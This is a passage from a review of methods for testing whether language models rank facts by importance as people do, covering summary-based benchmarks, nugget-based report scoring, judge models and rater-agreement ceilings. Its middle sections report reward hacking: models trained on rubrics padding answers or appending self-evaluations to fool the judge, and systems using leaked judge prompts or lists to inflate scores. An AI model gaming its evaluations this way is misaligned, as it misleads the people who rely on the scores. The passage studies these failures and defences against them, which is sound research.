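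That study included GPT-5.6 Terra, which had an F1 of 0.26 in PropAlign. When all the lists had the same length, its extra overlap with a reader was 4.2% of the list, compared with 4.0% between two readers. The model therefore did about as well as another reader, though that isn't a high standard, since readers share so little. The greater agreement between models is partly due to the procedure. The researchers kept each model's top choices but a random selection of each reader's highlights, and selecting the models' choices at random too halved the gap.

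To save money, the PropAlign team also switched off the step-by-step reasoning that the models can do before answering. This could matter more for direct questions than for matching, because choosing the most important clauses requires weighing the whole document, while matching mainly involves comparing one clause at a time with a sentence. Nobody has tested this for PropAlign, but a test would be affordable, since the model calls for the entire study cost $35.

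### The case for using summaries

Zeldes and Lin give three reasons for defining importance by what people put in summaries. The definition doesn't depend on features of the text, such as grammar or word order, so researchers can study how those features relate to importance without circular reasoning. It works for any kind of text, including speech. And people can easily agree on whether a summary mentions something. Direct ratings of importance are less consistent. In one crowdsourced collection that Lin and Zeldes cite in the GUM-SAGE paper, raters agreed only about 63% of the time, and its creators had to discard nearly 20% of the labels as untrustworthy.

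Zeldes and Lin also acknowledge the drawbacks of relying on a single summary. Using five is meant to solve them, because one writer's odd choice is unlikely to recur in the other summaries. The PropAlign results show that providing summaries also has a practical advantage. Without an example, Qwen was 27 F1 points behind Claude on direct questions but only about 11 behind when both had the summaries, so a cheap model can do much of the matching.

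These are good arguments that the method is consistent, but not that it measures importance. Two people who counted the words in each clause would agree perfectly, but their counts would be a poor guide to which clauses matter. As with K-QA and HealthBench, the agreement figures cover only matching.

The rules for writing the summaries also affect the scores. Writers have to include participants, times and places, which is partly why names and dates score high. The one-sentence limit leaves little room for anything else. When Liu and Zeldes asked people to write such summaries, nearly all found the limit very difficult, and one found a dense travel guide much harder than a vlog. A safety warning in a how-to guide could score 0 just because all five writers used their one sentence to describe the procedure.

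The PropAlign team acknowledges that its paper "presupposes, rather than proves" that summaries are the right standard, and that a model can't be expected to follow a definition it hasn't seen. It replies that direct questions have the same weakness, since models are bound to disagree if nobody defines importance for them. That criticism of the prompt is fair, because the prompt doesn't specify a reader, a purpose or a length. But researchers could fix this by adding those details to the question, whereas supplying the summaries would change what is being asked.

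PropAlign doesn't test models' own summaries. The team acknowledges that a working system would first have to obtain several summaries of each document, because in ordinary use there would be no human summaries to match. GUM-SAGE did this for people and things. Doing the same for clauses would measure the models' observed importance, and asking the models to rank all the same clauses would measure their stated importance. Researchers could then compare both with the same human scores.

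The study's dataset, PropAlignBank, covers 35,270 clauses in 275 documents. For 64 of the documents, people wrote all five summaries and did the matching. The other 211 are meant for training models. Four of their five summaries were written by models and corrected by people, and a program did the matching by combining GPT's and Claude's answers with linguistic clues. A model trained on those scores would therefore learn partly from other models' priorities.

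## Systems built to score well on fact checklists

Developers can use a list of important facts to build or train a system as well as to score it. The score can then rise even if the system is no better at judging what matters, for at least four reasons:

- The system has the list of facts or can guess it.
- The system shares the judge model's preferences, for example because both run on the same model.
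- The system includes as much as it can, so its answers cover listed facts along with everything else.
- The system learns to state importance ratings like a person's but goes on choosing facts as before.

Experiments have produced all of these except the mismatch between ratings and choices, which is only a possibility so far.

### Leaked prompts and lists

Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, measured how much a system gains from information about how a judge model will score it. They used their own RAG system, CRUCIBLE, which plans its answers around nuggets. For each request, CRUCIBLE reads the retrieved documents and lists questions that a good report should answer. For each question, it finds a passage that answers it and condenses that passage into one sentence with a citation. It then combines the best sentences into a report.

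The 19 requests came from a 2024 TREC contest in writing reports from Chinese, Russian and Persian documents. Assessors read the documents and wrote 10 to 20 questions for each request without a model's help. In the example about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, one question was how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson. AutoArgue, a program that used Meta's Llama 3.3, checked which questions each report answered and whether the cited documents supported its sentences. Nugget recall is the share of questions answered, with every question counting equally.

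The table gives scores from a companion paper, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

| | Nugget recall | Sentences that answer a listed question | Citations that support their sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRUCIBLE | 0.584 | 0.805 | 0.595 |
| CRUCIBLE with the judge's own checks | 0.562 | 0.826 | 0.932 |
| BulletPoints | 0.508 | 0.468 | 0.835 |
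| GINGER | 0.230 | 0.219 | 0.450 |
| GINGER running on Llama | 0.167 | 0.127 | 0.438 |
| GPTResearcher | 0.177 | 0.265 | 0.571 |

CRUCIBLE's designers had these measures in mind. GINGER also works with nuggets, but its designers were preparing for the contest that used AutoNuggetizer. GPTResearcher is a general-purpose tool. Dietz and colleagues take CRUCIBLE's lead as a sign that knowing the scoring method helps. That is plausible, but the systems differ in many other ways, and BulletPoints, one of the best entries in the 2024 contest, comes much closer to CRUCIBLE's score.

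The effect of leaked prompts is easier to isolate. The team had CRUCIBLE run AutoArgue's own checks on its draft sentences and discard those that failed. The share of supported citations rose from 0.595 to 0.932, while nugget recall fell slightly. In an earlier version of the experiment, a bug had left out part of CRUCIBLE's instructions. Citation support in that version started higher, at 0.81 to 0.90 depending on the report's length, and the citation check raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97. Knowing the prompts therefore helped CRUCIBLE's sentences pass the judge's checks without helping its reports cover more of what the assessors wanted.

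To simulate the most serious leak, in which a system predicts the list perfectly, Dietz and colleagues gave CRUCIBLE the assessors' questions instead of its own. Nugget recall rose by 42% to 65%, depending on length. Increases of that size would raise the 0.584 recall in the table to roughly 0.83 to 0.96.

A report written from the leaked list may well be better for a reader who wants what the assessors wanted. But its score doesn't show how well the system would do on the next request, when nobody supplies the list. There is also little evidence from human readers. The researchers themselves compared two reports on the Roundup lawsuits, one from the ordinary system and one from a system that used both the prompts and the list, and couldn't agree on which had more relevant facts, though one of them found the altered system's citations more trustworthy.

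Results from TREC's 2025 contests suggest that the judge, AutoArgue, no longer distinguished between versions of CRUCIBLE. Versions that used the citation check all got citation scores from 0.97 to 0.99. In a different contest, where people checked the citations, the team's methods scored from 0.59 to 0.80.

### Systems that share a model with the list's author

Another program, DoGMaTiQ (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), writes the lists used for scoring. A language model summarizes each relevant document and writes questions from the summary. The program then merges questions with the same meaning, and a classifier picks the best 20 using 19 features, such as relevance and how well a question suits the requester's background.

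Li and colleagues ranked 59 submissions to a 2025 TREC report-writing contest using DoGMaTiQ's lists and compared the result with the ranking from human-written lists. Kendall's tau was 0.734 when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the questions, but 0.319 when Llama 3.3 did. This means the two rankings ordered about 87 of every 100 pairs of submissions the same way with Claude's questions and about 66 with Llama's.

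Ten of the submissions used CRUCIBLE, which also ran on Llama. On the Llama-written lists, these ten formed a separate cluster, with much higher scores than their results on the human lists would predict. No such cluster appeared on the Claude-written lists. This is good evidence that running on the same model that wrote the list can inflate a system's score, even when nobody leaks the list. The data are separate from those in *Insider Knowledge*, but all six of that paper's authors also worked on DoGMaTiQ.

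The inflated scores may not explain the whole drop in tau, because Llama's questions were also less tailored to the requester. With only each team's top-priority submission included, tau for the Llama lists rose to 0.485, still well below the 0.748 for Claude's. Both had a tau of 0.505 against a ranking for which people wrote the lists and matched the reports to them, although Claude's lists did better near the top of that ranking.

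The obvious defense is to make the lists with a model from another family, and the absence of the cluster on Claude's lists supports this. A fuller test would add a version of CRUCIBLE that runs on Claude and score both versions with both sets of lists. Li and colleagues expect the Claude version to get inflated scores on Claude's lists, but they didn't build it.

*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) found no robust evidence that model judges broadly miss errors in answers by their own model. The errors were planted contradictions of the source, and the judges didn't know who wrote each answer. But a model could judge errors fairly and still favor the facts it would have chosen itself. Using a judge from a different model family doesn't guarantee independence, either. In Nakayashiki and Watanabe's study of highlights, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 agreed with each other more than readers did about which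 sentences mattered.

### Training on weighted criteria

Developers also use checklists like HealthBench's, called rubrics, to train models. The model writes several answers to a question, a judge model scores each one against the weighted criteria, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. After thousands of rounds, even a small weakness in the scoring can have a large effect. When a model gains points without serving the purpose behind them, researchers call it *reward hacking*. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes one team's 2025 report that models were adding long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge.

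Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, with another model judging its answers against a set of criteria. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the criteria for which the judge had newly begun to give credit. With a weaker judge, GPT-4o mini, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the new credits for medical answers early in training and 65% later. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made similar mistakes, such as giving full credit to answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or were merely on the right topic.

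A stronger judge can't fix a checklist that rewards the wrong thing, though. The panel favored the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of medical questions when it used the checklist, but favored the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

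One would expect this from a model that has learned to include everything. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight in their checklists was for including something and only 8.6% for avoiding something. HealthBench is less lopsided, at 76.1% and 22.5%. Longer answers also satisfied more of the criteria for including things. The researchers note that these correlations don't prove that the imbalance caused the decline.

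*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the points, which lets minor criteria make up for a major one. Its first experiment involved no training, only edits to 300 medical answers. Naming one more relevant item, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while removing the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, so an answer could score higher after both changes.

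They then trained Qwen3-4B on such rewards and scored it on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the model's score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is its score on the physician-validated Consensus criteria, which were not used in training.

| | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
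| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. Given only the prompt "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both Consensus criteria, one of which required it not to bury the advice to seek care.

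Two common defenses, limiting length and changing the weights of criteria, barely helped. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness almost unchanged. Length limits do expose padding. For instance, when CRUCIBLE could use up to 20 sentences per nugget instead of one, the number of listed facts per sentence fell from 0.448 to 0.030. But a short answer can still contain the wrong facts. Giving important criteria more points may not be enough either, if an answer can make up those points elsewhere.

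Grouping the criteria worked better. An answer gets credit for a group only if it meets all of the positive criteria in that group and none of the negative ones. If *W*ₖ is the sum of the points in group *k*, ignoring minus signs, and *S*ₖ is 1 if the answer passes the group and 0 if not, the score is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k S_k}{\sum_k W_k}$$

In the invented example of the baby's fever, suppose the criteria about seeing a doctor (+10) and aspirin (−8) form one group, worth 18. The criteria about asking the temperature (+5) and explaining how to take it (+2) form another, worth 7.

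| Answer | Weighted sum | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Says only to see a doctor | 59% | 72% |
| Covers both temperature criteria but omits the doctor | 41% | 28% |
| Says to see a doctor, asks the temperature, suggests aspirin | 41% | 0% |

Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Asking the judge for one overall score worked about as well, so the benefit seems to come from not rewarding each criterion separately. The rewritten groups also had failure clauses, which void a group if the answer does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care. In the editing test, recommending a needless test lowered the score by 5.8 points with this penalty, whereas it had raised the weighted sum by 0.3. But after training, the clauses improved appropriateness by only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

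No version matched the original model's appropriateness, and even the best one wrote answers about three times as long. All these scores come from a judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, not from clinicians. When two judge models compared answers without a checklist, both preferred the original model's medical answers to those of the model trained on the weighted sum. For writing tasks, both almost always preferred the trained model's answers, so training on a checklist doesn't always make answers worse.

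### Hidden lists and lists written by people

Hiding the checklist is the natural defense against a system built to score well on it. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of this defense in training. It removed a random part of the checklist at each step so that no criterion earned points every time. GPT-4o mini judged the answers during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged answers to other questions as a check.

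With no criteria hidden, the score Claude gave an 8-billion-parameter model on HealthBench Hard peaked at 31.2% and averaged 28.2% late in training, even as the score from GPT-4o mini kept rising. Hiding about half of the criteria raised the late average to 30.1%, and on science questions it raised the late average from 50.4% to 57.4%. Performance still declined after its peak, though on the science questions it fell by 16.4 points instead of 21.5. This method protects less well than a secret list because the model eventually trains on every criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty criteria before training begins, which could be used alongside this method.

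Dietz and colleagues recommend testing systems on platforms that score them without revealing the prompts or the list. They have contributed their altered versions of CRUCIBLE to TREC Auto-Judge, a 2026 contest that tests judge models. However, a secret list protects a test only if systems can't guess it. Li and colleagues paired ten human-written questions about a meteorite with DoGMaTiQ's closest matches, and only two pairs clearly asked for the same thing. The comparison covered one topic and used a model from 2024, so a newer model might guess more.

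In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz doubts that technical safeguards will last. Developers can build hidden labels, varied prompts and panels of judges into their own systems, and these safeguards then no longer provide an independent check. Dietz therefore wants people to judge current systems afresh in every round of testing. Dietz argues this point rather than testing it experimentally, but the inflated scores of the CRUCIBLE submissions are consistent with it.

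A list written by people is also harder for a model to reproduce. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, the June 2026 proposal with must, should and avoid categories, warns that people who edit a model's draft tend to accept its choices. In its prototype, experts therefore go first, reading answers in random order without seeing which system wrote them and highlighting or noting what matters. The model may then reword a note as a clear question, but it can't propose facts of its own. Before saving a question, the expert can see which answers would get credit for it.

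The avoid category adds penalties, which most training checklists lack. An expert could use it to penalize the aspirin suggestion, or a true but distracting list of rare diseases. It can't cover every way an answer might go wrong, because there are too many. The proposal reports no test of whether such lists reduce gaming. Researchers could test this by training two copies of the same model, one with the avoid items on its list and one without, and then asking people to compare the answers.

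### Ratings that change while choices stay the same

A developer could also train a model on human importance ratings until its own ratings matched them, without changing what it puts in a summary. None of the experiments on CRUCIBLE, DoGMaTiQ or rubric training tests for this, because they all score finished answers. This is a realistic possibility because GPT-4o's ratings already matched experts' ratings much better than its summaries did in the study by Trienes and colleagues. Evaluators can guard against it by checking the model's summaries as well as its ratings.

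### Real gains from writing toward a list

A person writing a report might begin by listing the questions it should answer, so planning an answer around nuggets isn't cheating in itself. Without leaked prompts or questions, CRUCIBLE covered 58% of the assessors' questions, compared with 51% for BulletPoints. However, CRUCIBLE's developers acknowledge working closely with AutoArgue's developers, which may have helped.

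Document search provides better evidence, because people judged the results. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) used a judge model's labels to reorder the results of existing search systems. Human assessors found the new results better, but the judge became worse at ranking systems once they used its labels. Its tau with the human ranking fell from 0.89 to 0.63, and was only 0.38 among the top ten. The same model can therefore improve a system and be a poor choice for measuring the improvement.

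Better coverage could come from finding and citing facts more reliably, without any change in how the system ranks facts by importance. In the 2025 contests, CRUCIBLE's nugget recall rose from 0.27 to 0.33 when its developers put more effort into the questions it set itself. This result bears more directly on importance because it suggests the system had become better at predicting what the assessors would ask for, although people would need to read the reports to confirm that they were more useful.

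## How far people agree and what score a model can reach

People often disagree about which facts matter, so no single ranking can match everyone's. To judge how well a model's ranking matches people's rankings, we need to know how well those rankings match each other and why they differ.

Raters may disagree because some are careless or misunderstand the question, because they know different things, or because they want the information for different purposes. Only carelessness and misunderstanding are errors. A beginner who rates background as essential and an expert who would cut it can both be right about what they need.

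### Telling error from real difference

In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, each expert gave a short reason for every rating. The reasons help explain why the five astrophysicists disagreed so much about whether a summary should cover a study's challenges or limitations. One rated this a 5 because such material makes up most of a discussion section. Another rated it a 1 because only someone interested in the full paper would need so much detail. The two seem to have had different purposes in mind. A third rated it a 2 but added that it depends on how significant the limitations are, which suggests the question was too general.

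On another question, about the broader field a study belongs to, the raters disagreed about what readers already know. Two rated it 1 because they thought experts would fill in the context, while another rated it 4. They nearly all agreed about the main findings, which they rated 5, 5, 4, 5 and 5.

One way to find labeling errors is to ask raters for their reasons. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) counts a label as variation if the rater had a valid reason for it, and as an error otherwise. Raters judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each label. In a second round, they judged whether each explanation made sense. This produced 7,732 judgments for only 500 items, so the method takes a lot of work. GPT-4 found the errors better than other automatic methods did, but not as well as people.

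A cheaper check is to have the same person rate the same items again, after long enough to forget the first ratings. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) did this after five months. People's new ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.79 with their earlier ones, compared with about 0.67 between different people. Dividing 0.67 by 0.79 gives 0.85, a rough estimate of how closely two people would agree without the random variation in their answers. By this estimate, that variation accounts for more than half of the gap between 0.67 and perfect agreement.

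In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of pairs of model responses on a five-point scale. Two people's ratings for similarity of meaning differed by more than a point in 18.5% of comparisons. When raters saw 24 of the pairs again, they gave 19 the same rating as before and changed the other five by no more than a point. This repeat sample is small, but these raters appear to have had steady standards that differed from one person to the next.

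Comparing groups of raters can reveal real differences even when individuals are inconsistent. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), 19 people judged the safety of conversations in two phases. Their answers were less consistent than the researchers had hoped, but still differed significantly by country and gender.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that uses such groups to separate careless answers from real disagreement. It assumes that each rater either gives their group's view or answers carelessly. In a simulation with 150 raters, its estimates of how careful each rater was correlated with the true values at 0.81. An older method, which assumes that every item has one right answer, reached 0.58. That assumption can make careful members of a minority look careless.

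Repeat ratings won't reveal a misunderstanding, because someone who misreads a question will probably misread it the same way again. Differences between groups could come from either knowledge or purpose. To find out which, researchers could give both groups the same background information or assign them the same purpose. Pichert and Anderson assigned purposes by asking people to read a story as either a homebuyer or a burglar.

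Few studies collect the data needed to separate noise from real disagreement. *Consistency is Key* (2023), a systematic review of research on language technology, found that researchers rarely report how well raters agree with themselves. In HealthBench, no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas could attribute 2.4% of the variation in judgments to some physicians being more lenient than others and 15.8% to the criteria. The remaining 81.8% could be noise or real differences of opinion about particular cases. Noise may well be a large part of it, since they cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined the same borderline biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

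### What the reader already knows

Peyrard (2018), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, proposes a formula in which a fact matters more the more prominent it is in the source, and less the better the reader already knows it. Let *d*ᵢ be fact *i*'s share of the source and *k*ᵢ its share of the reader's background knowledge. The importance of the fact is then

$$w_i = \frac{1}{C}\cdot\frac{d_i^{\alpha}}{k_i^{\beta}}, \qquad C = \sum_i \frac{d_i^{\alpha}}{k_i^{\beta}}$$

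The numbers α and β set how much prominence and novelty count, and dividing by *C* makes the importances add up to 1. This is one of four requirements from which Peyrard derives the formula. Two others are that a fact's importance must rise with its prominence and fall with its familiarity, when the other is held fixed. The fourth is that the effects of prominence and familiarity must add together on a logarithmic scale.

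Suppose half of a newspaper article about gravitational waves explains what they are. All its facts are equally familiar to a beginner, while an astronomer already knows the explanation well. The table uses invented numbers, with α and β both set to 1.

| Fact | Share of the article | Beginner's knowledge | Astronomer's knowledge | Importance to the beginner | Importance to the astronomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
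| What gravitational waves are | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| The new signal came from two merging black holes | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| The distance to them is uncertain | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

For the astronomer, dividing each fact's share of the article by its share of knowledge gives 0.625, 3 and 2. These add up to 5.625, so the explanation's importance is 0.625/5.625, or about 0.11. The explanation ranks first for the beginner and last for the astronomer. Spearman's rho between their rankings is −0.5, although neither has made a mistake.

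The theory also explains why two people with the same knowledge might disagree. If many facts have nearly the same importance, many summaries are equally good, and the order of the facts is close to arbitrary. Peyrard measures this by the entropy of the importance values, which is highest when they are all equal.

The formula handles a reader's purpose less well. Peyrard suggests giving facts that interest a reader a low value of *k*, as if the reader didn't know them. In the Mill Street example, this would rank the cost of the work higher for the contractor, but the theory doesn't specify how much higher. The formula also leaves out consequences. The boil-water warning appears once in the notice, like every other fact, so for a resident who knows none of the facts, the formula ranks it no higher than the ten-year plan. The formula also doesn't cover the knowledge needed to see why a fact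 matters, such as a physician's knowledge of a side effect that a patient has never heard of.

Peyrard tested the theory on the entries in two summarization contests, treating words as facts. For general summaries, scores based on the formula had a Kendall's tau of 0.29 with human Pyramid scores, compared with 0.23 for the best earlier method. But Peyrard assumed in this test that readers knew every word equally well, so their knowledge had no effect on the ranking. A second test used summaries for people who had already read ten earlier articles, and took *k* from those articles. The formula's lead was much smaller in that test, 0.211 to 0.205. The theory helps explain why readers differ, but these results are weak evidence that it predicts what a particular reader needs.

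### The agreement ceiling

Even a model that knew exactly what raters have in common would not agree perfectly with any one of them. Suppose each rating is the sum of a value *t* that all raters share and a deviation *e* that belongs to one rater. If the deviations are unrelated and equally large, the correlation between two raters is

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(t)}{\mathrm{Var}(t)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

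A model that gave exactly *t* would have no deviation of its own. Its correlation with one rater would be

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(t)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(t)}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(t)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}} = \sqrt{r}$$

For example, if two raters correlate at 0.25, a model can correlate with either of them at up to 0.5. A model can therefore agree with people much better than they agree with each other, because comparing it with a person involves only one person's deviations instead of two.

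Many researchers have assumed that a model can't agree with human raters more than the raters agree with each other. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) tested this by simulating two erratic raters and training a simple model on their labels. The raters had a kappa of only 0.16 with each other, but the model's kappa with them was about 0.35. A model's agreement with the raters could still exceed the agreement between raters when the raters had different standards, but not when the model lacked too much of the information they used.

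Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives a more general version of the ceiling that allows raters to disagree more about some items than others. If this ceiling is right, its square should predict the correlation between two rounds of ratings by similar people. Cumlin checked this by splitting the raters in each of four collections into two halves. For movie ratings, the predicted and actual correlations were both 0.73. The worst prediction was 0.26, for one set of speech recordings where the actual correlation was 0.30.

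### GPT-4o compared with the ceiling

The square root of *r* is the right ceiling only for comparisons with single raters, like those Trienes and colleagues made. The table gives this ceiling for each of their four fields.

| | Trials | Language research | Astrophysics | Meetings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Agreement ceiling | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
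| GPT-4o's stated importance | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o's observed importance | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 | not tested | 0.25 |

The correlation for GPT-4o's stated importance averages 0.53. This is 90% of the ceiling, the score a perfect model would get, and well above the correlation of 0.37 between two experts.

Excluding meetings, the ceiling averages 0.53, more than twice GPT-4o's score for observed importance. Disagreement between the experts therefore can't explain why GPT-4o's summaries match the experts' priorities so poorly, though the other explanations for the gap between ratings and summaries still apply.

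Accounting for GPT-4o's inconsistency makes its stated importance look even better. When a model's answers vary from run to run, the ceiling falls to roughly the square root of the product of the human correlation and the model's correlation with itself, a formula used in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026). GPT-4o's ratings in two runs correlated at between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the field, which lowers the average ceiling from 0.59 to 0.51. Its score of 0.53 is slightly above that. Its observed importance hardly varied between runs, so the same correction makes almost no difference to that measure.

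### How much to trust the ceiling

The ceiling is only an estimate, so a model can score above it, as GPT-4o did with 0.44 in astrophysics. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each. Trienes and colleagues had enough raters but only 10 to 21 questions per field. They also used Spearman's correlation, but the formula is exact only for Pearson's.

Estimates of the ceiling are most uncertain when agreement is low. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of model judges, estimates a ceiling of about 0.30 from the ratings of workers who barely agreed with each other. Applying the formula to both ends of the published interval for that agreement gives ceilings from about 0.14 to 0.40. The study presents its figure as context that depends on its assumptions, not as a universal limit. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends reporting confidence intervals and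 looking for patterns in the disagreement.

A range can show this uncertainty. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, written for brain research, first compares each person with the average of everyone, which gives too high a ceiling because the average includes that person. It then compares each person with the average of the others, which gives too low a ceiling because that average comes from limited data. For astrophysics, applying this method to the experts' average correlations gives a range of roughly 0.26 to 0.57, so a score of 0.44 is possible after all. GPT-4o's stated importance scores within the range in every field except meetings, where it scores slightly below. Its observed importance scores below the range in all three fields tested.

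The assumption that raters share one ranking is harder to check. If the five astrophysicists belonged to two camps, their "shared" ranking would be a blend that none of them holds. There is weak evidence of such a split. The correlations between pairs of astrophysicists had a standard deviation of 0.44, whereas with 13 questions chance would produce about 0.28 if all pairs really agreed equally well. The evidence is weak because there were only ten pairs, and each expert was in four of them.

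The ceiling also applies only to a model that gives everyone the same ranking. A model that ranked items by one person's settled views could score as high as the square root of the correlation between that person's first and repeat ratings. For the image ratings described above, that would raise the ceiling from 0.82 to 0.89. If the astrophysicists were as consistent as the image raters, tailoring the ranking to each of them would raise the ceiling from 0.40 to 0.89. Their consistency is unknown because they rated each question only once.

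A model that reaches the ceiling may still have more to learn about importance. The guidance in the brain-research toolbox is to look for a better model when the best one falls short of the ceiling, and to collect better data when it reaches a low ceiling. By that rule, the next step in astrophysics is to collect more ratings of clearer questions.

### How averaging raises the ceiling

Averaging several people's ratings cancels part of their individual deviations. If two raters correlate at *r*, the reliability of an average of *n* raters, meaning its expected correlation with the average of *n* other raters, is given by the Spearman-Brown formula. The ceiling is the square root of the reliability:

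$$R_n = \frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = \sqrt{R_n}$$

The table shows how the ceiling would rise in the four fields if researchers compared the model with an average instead of with single experts.

| | One rater | Average of 5 | Average of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Trials | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Language research | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Astrophysics | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.89 |

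Averaging several people's ratings also raises a model's score, without any change in the model. GPT-4o's ratings would correlate at about 0.77 with the average of the five astrophysicists' ratings, compared with 0.44 for a typical astrophysicist's. A correlation with human ratings is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many people's ratings were averaged.

With enough raters, the average score can be precise even when individual raters agree poorly. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored language learners' fluency. The average correlation between two raters' scores was 0.39, about the same as for the experts in the importance study. The average of all 80 raters' scores had a reliability of 0.98, so a model's scores could correlate with it at up to 0.99. A single rater's scores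 correlated with that average at about 0.62, so a model has room to do much better than a typical rater.

A higher ceiling also makes it easier to tell when a low score is due to the model. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe places looked in images. A single rating had a reliability of 0.14, which set the ceiling at 0.37. Averaging about seven ratings per image raised the ceiling to 0.74. The model's correlation was 0.26, or 36% of that ceiling, so most of the shortfall came from the model rather than from unreliable ratings.

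### Whether to average disagreement or keep it

The speaking test is the best case for averaging. If raters differ mainly because of noise, the average is closer to the truth than any single rating, and it gives every model the same target. Averaging votes at TREC also made systems easier to tell apart. But averaging removes real differences between raters along with the noise. A fact gets an average of 3 if ten people all rate it 3, but also if five rate it 5 because they find it essential and five rate it 1 because they find it useless.

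Research on differences in people's labels, which *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) calls human label variation, has produced several alternatives to averaging, including keeping the full spread of judgments. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that training on majority labels forces a model to express false confidence about ambiguous items. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a large comparison of ways to train on disagreement, in which training on the share of votes for each label and training on each person's label separately both beat more complex methods.

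The spread in people's ratings can also make a test fairer. Leaving out a fact everyone considers vital is a clear failure, but a model that leaves out a disputed fact may only have sided with a minority. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) therefore scores agreed and disputed items separately. This requires several raters per item. In HealthBench, 94% of cases have exactly two physicians' judgments, so any disagreement in those cases is a tie, with no minority to identify.

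Keeping the spread of people's answers has two drawbacks. It preserves careless answers along with sincere ones. It also rewards a model for predicting how people divide rather than for choosing well. A model that correctly predicts that 40% of readers want a fact must still decide whether to include it.

Scoring each group of readers separately solves that problem when the groups want different things. In Ivey and colleagues' simulation, 20% of the raters belonged to a minority and each item had only five labels. As the groups disagreed more often, methods that estimated a single answer became less accurate about the minority's views. Scoring by group recovered most of both groups' views, though it was less accurate for the minority, which supplied less data. However, the simulated groups were idealized, because their members always agreed unless they were careless.

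Pichert and Anderson's experiment is better evidence of how far people agree about importance in particular. The two halves of each group agreed closely, which by the Spearman-Brown formula implies a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 between two individual readers with the same purpose. Part of that agreement comes from details that everyone found trivial, but the homebuyers' and burglars' rankings were still almost unrelated. Averaging the two groups would have hidden this difference, which was the main finding.

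Choosing the right groups is difficult. Borgohain and Mariathas found no effect on disagreement when physicians judged cases in their own specialty, but they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician judged, so they could have missed a real effect. For importance, it is probably better to group people by what they plan to do with the information than by age or nationality, since the homebuyers and burglars were similar students who differed only in the purpose they were given.

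Researchers could combine these approaches by scoring each group separately, averaging the ratings within it to reduce noise, and reporting the spread that remains. A few people per group can be enough. If two members of a group correlate at 0.5, a model's correlation with the average of five members has a ceiling of 0.91.

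## Designing a test against users and experts

Each of the seven cases in the table supplies part of a test of whether a model ranks facts by importance as people do.

| Case | Who sets the weights | What they weigh | Does it test the model's own ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
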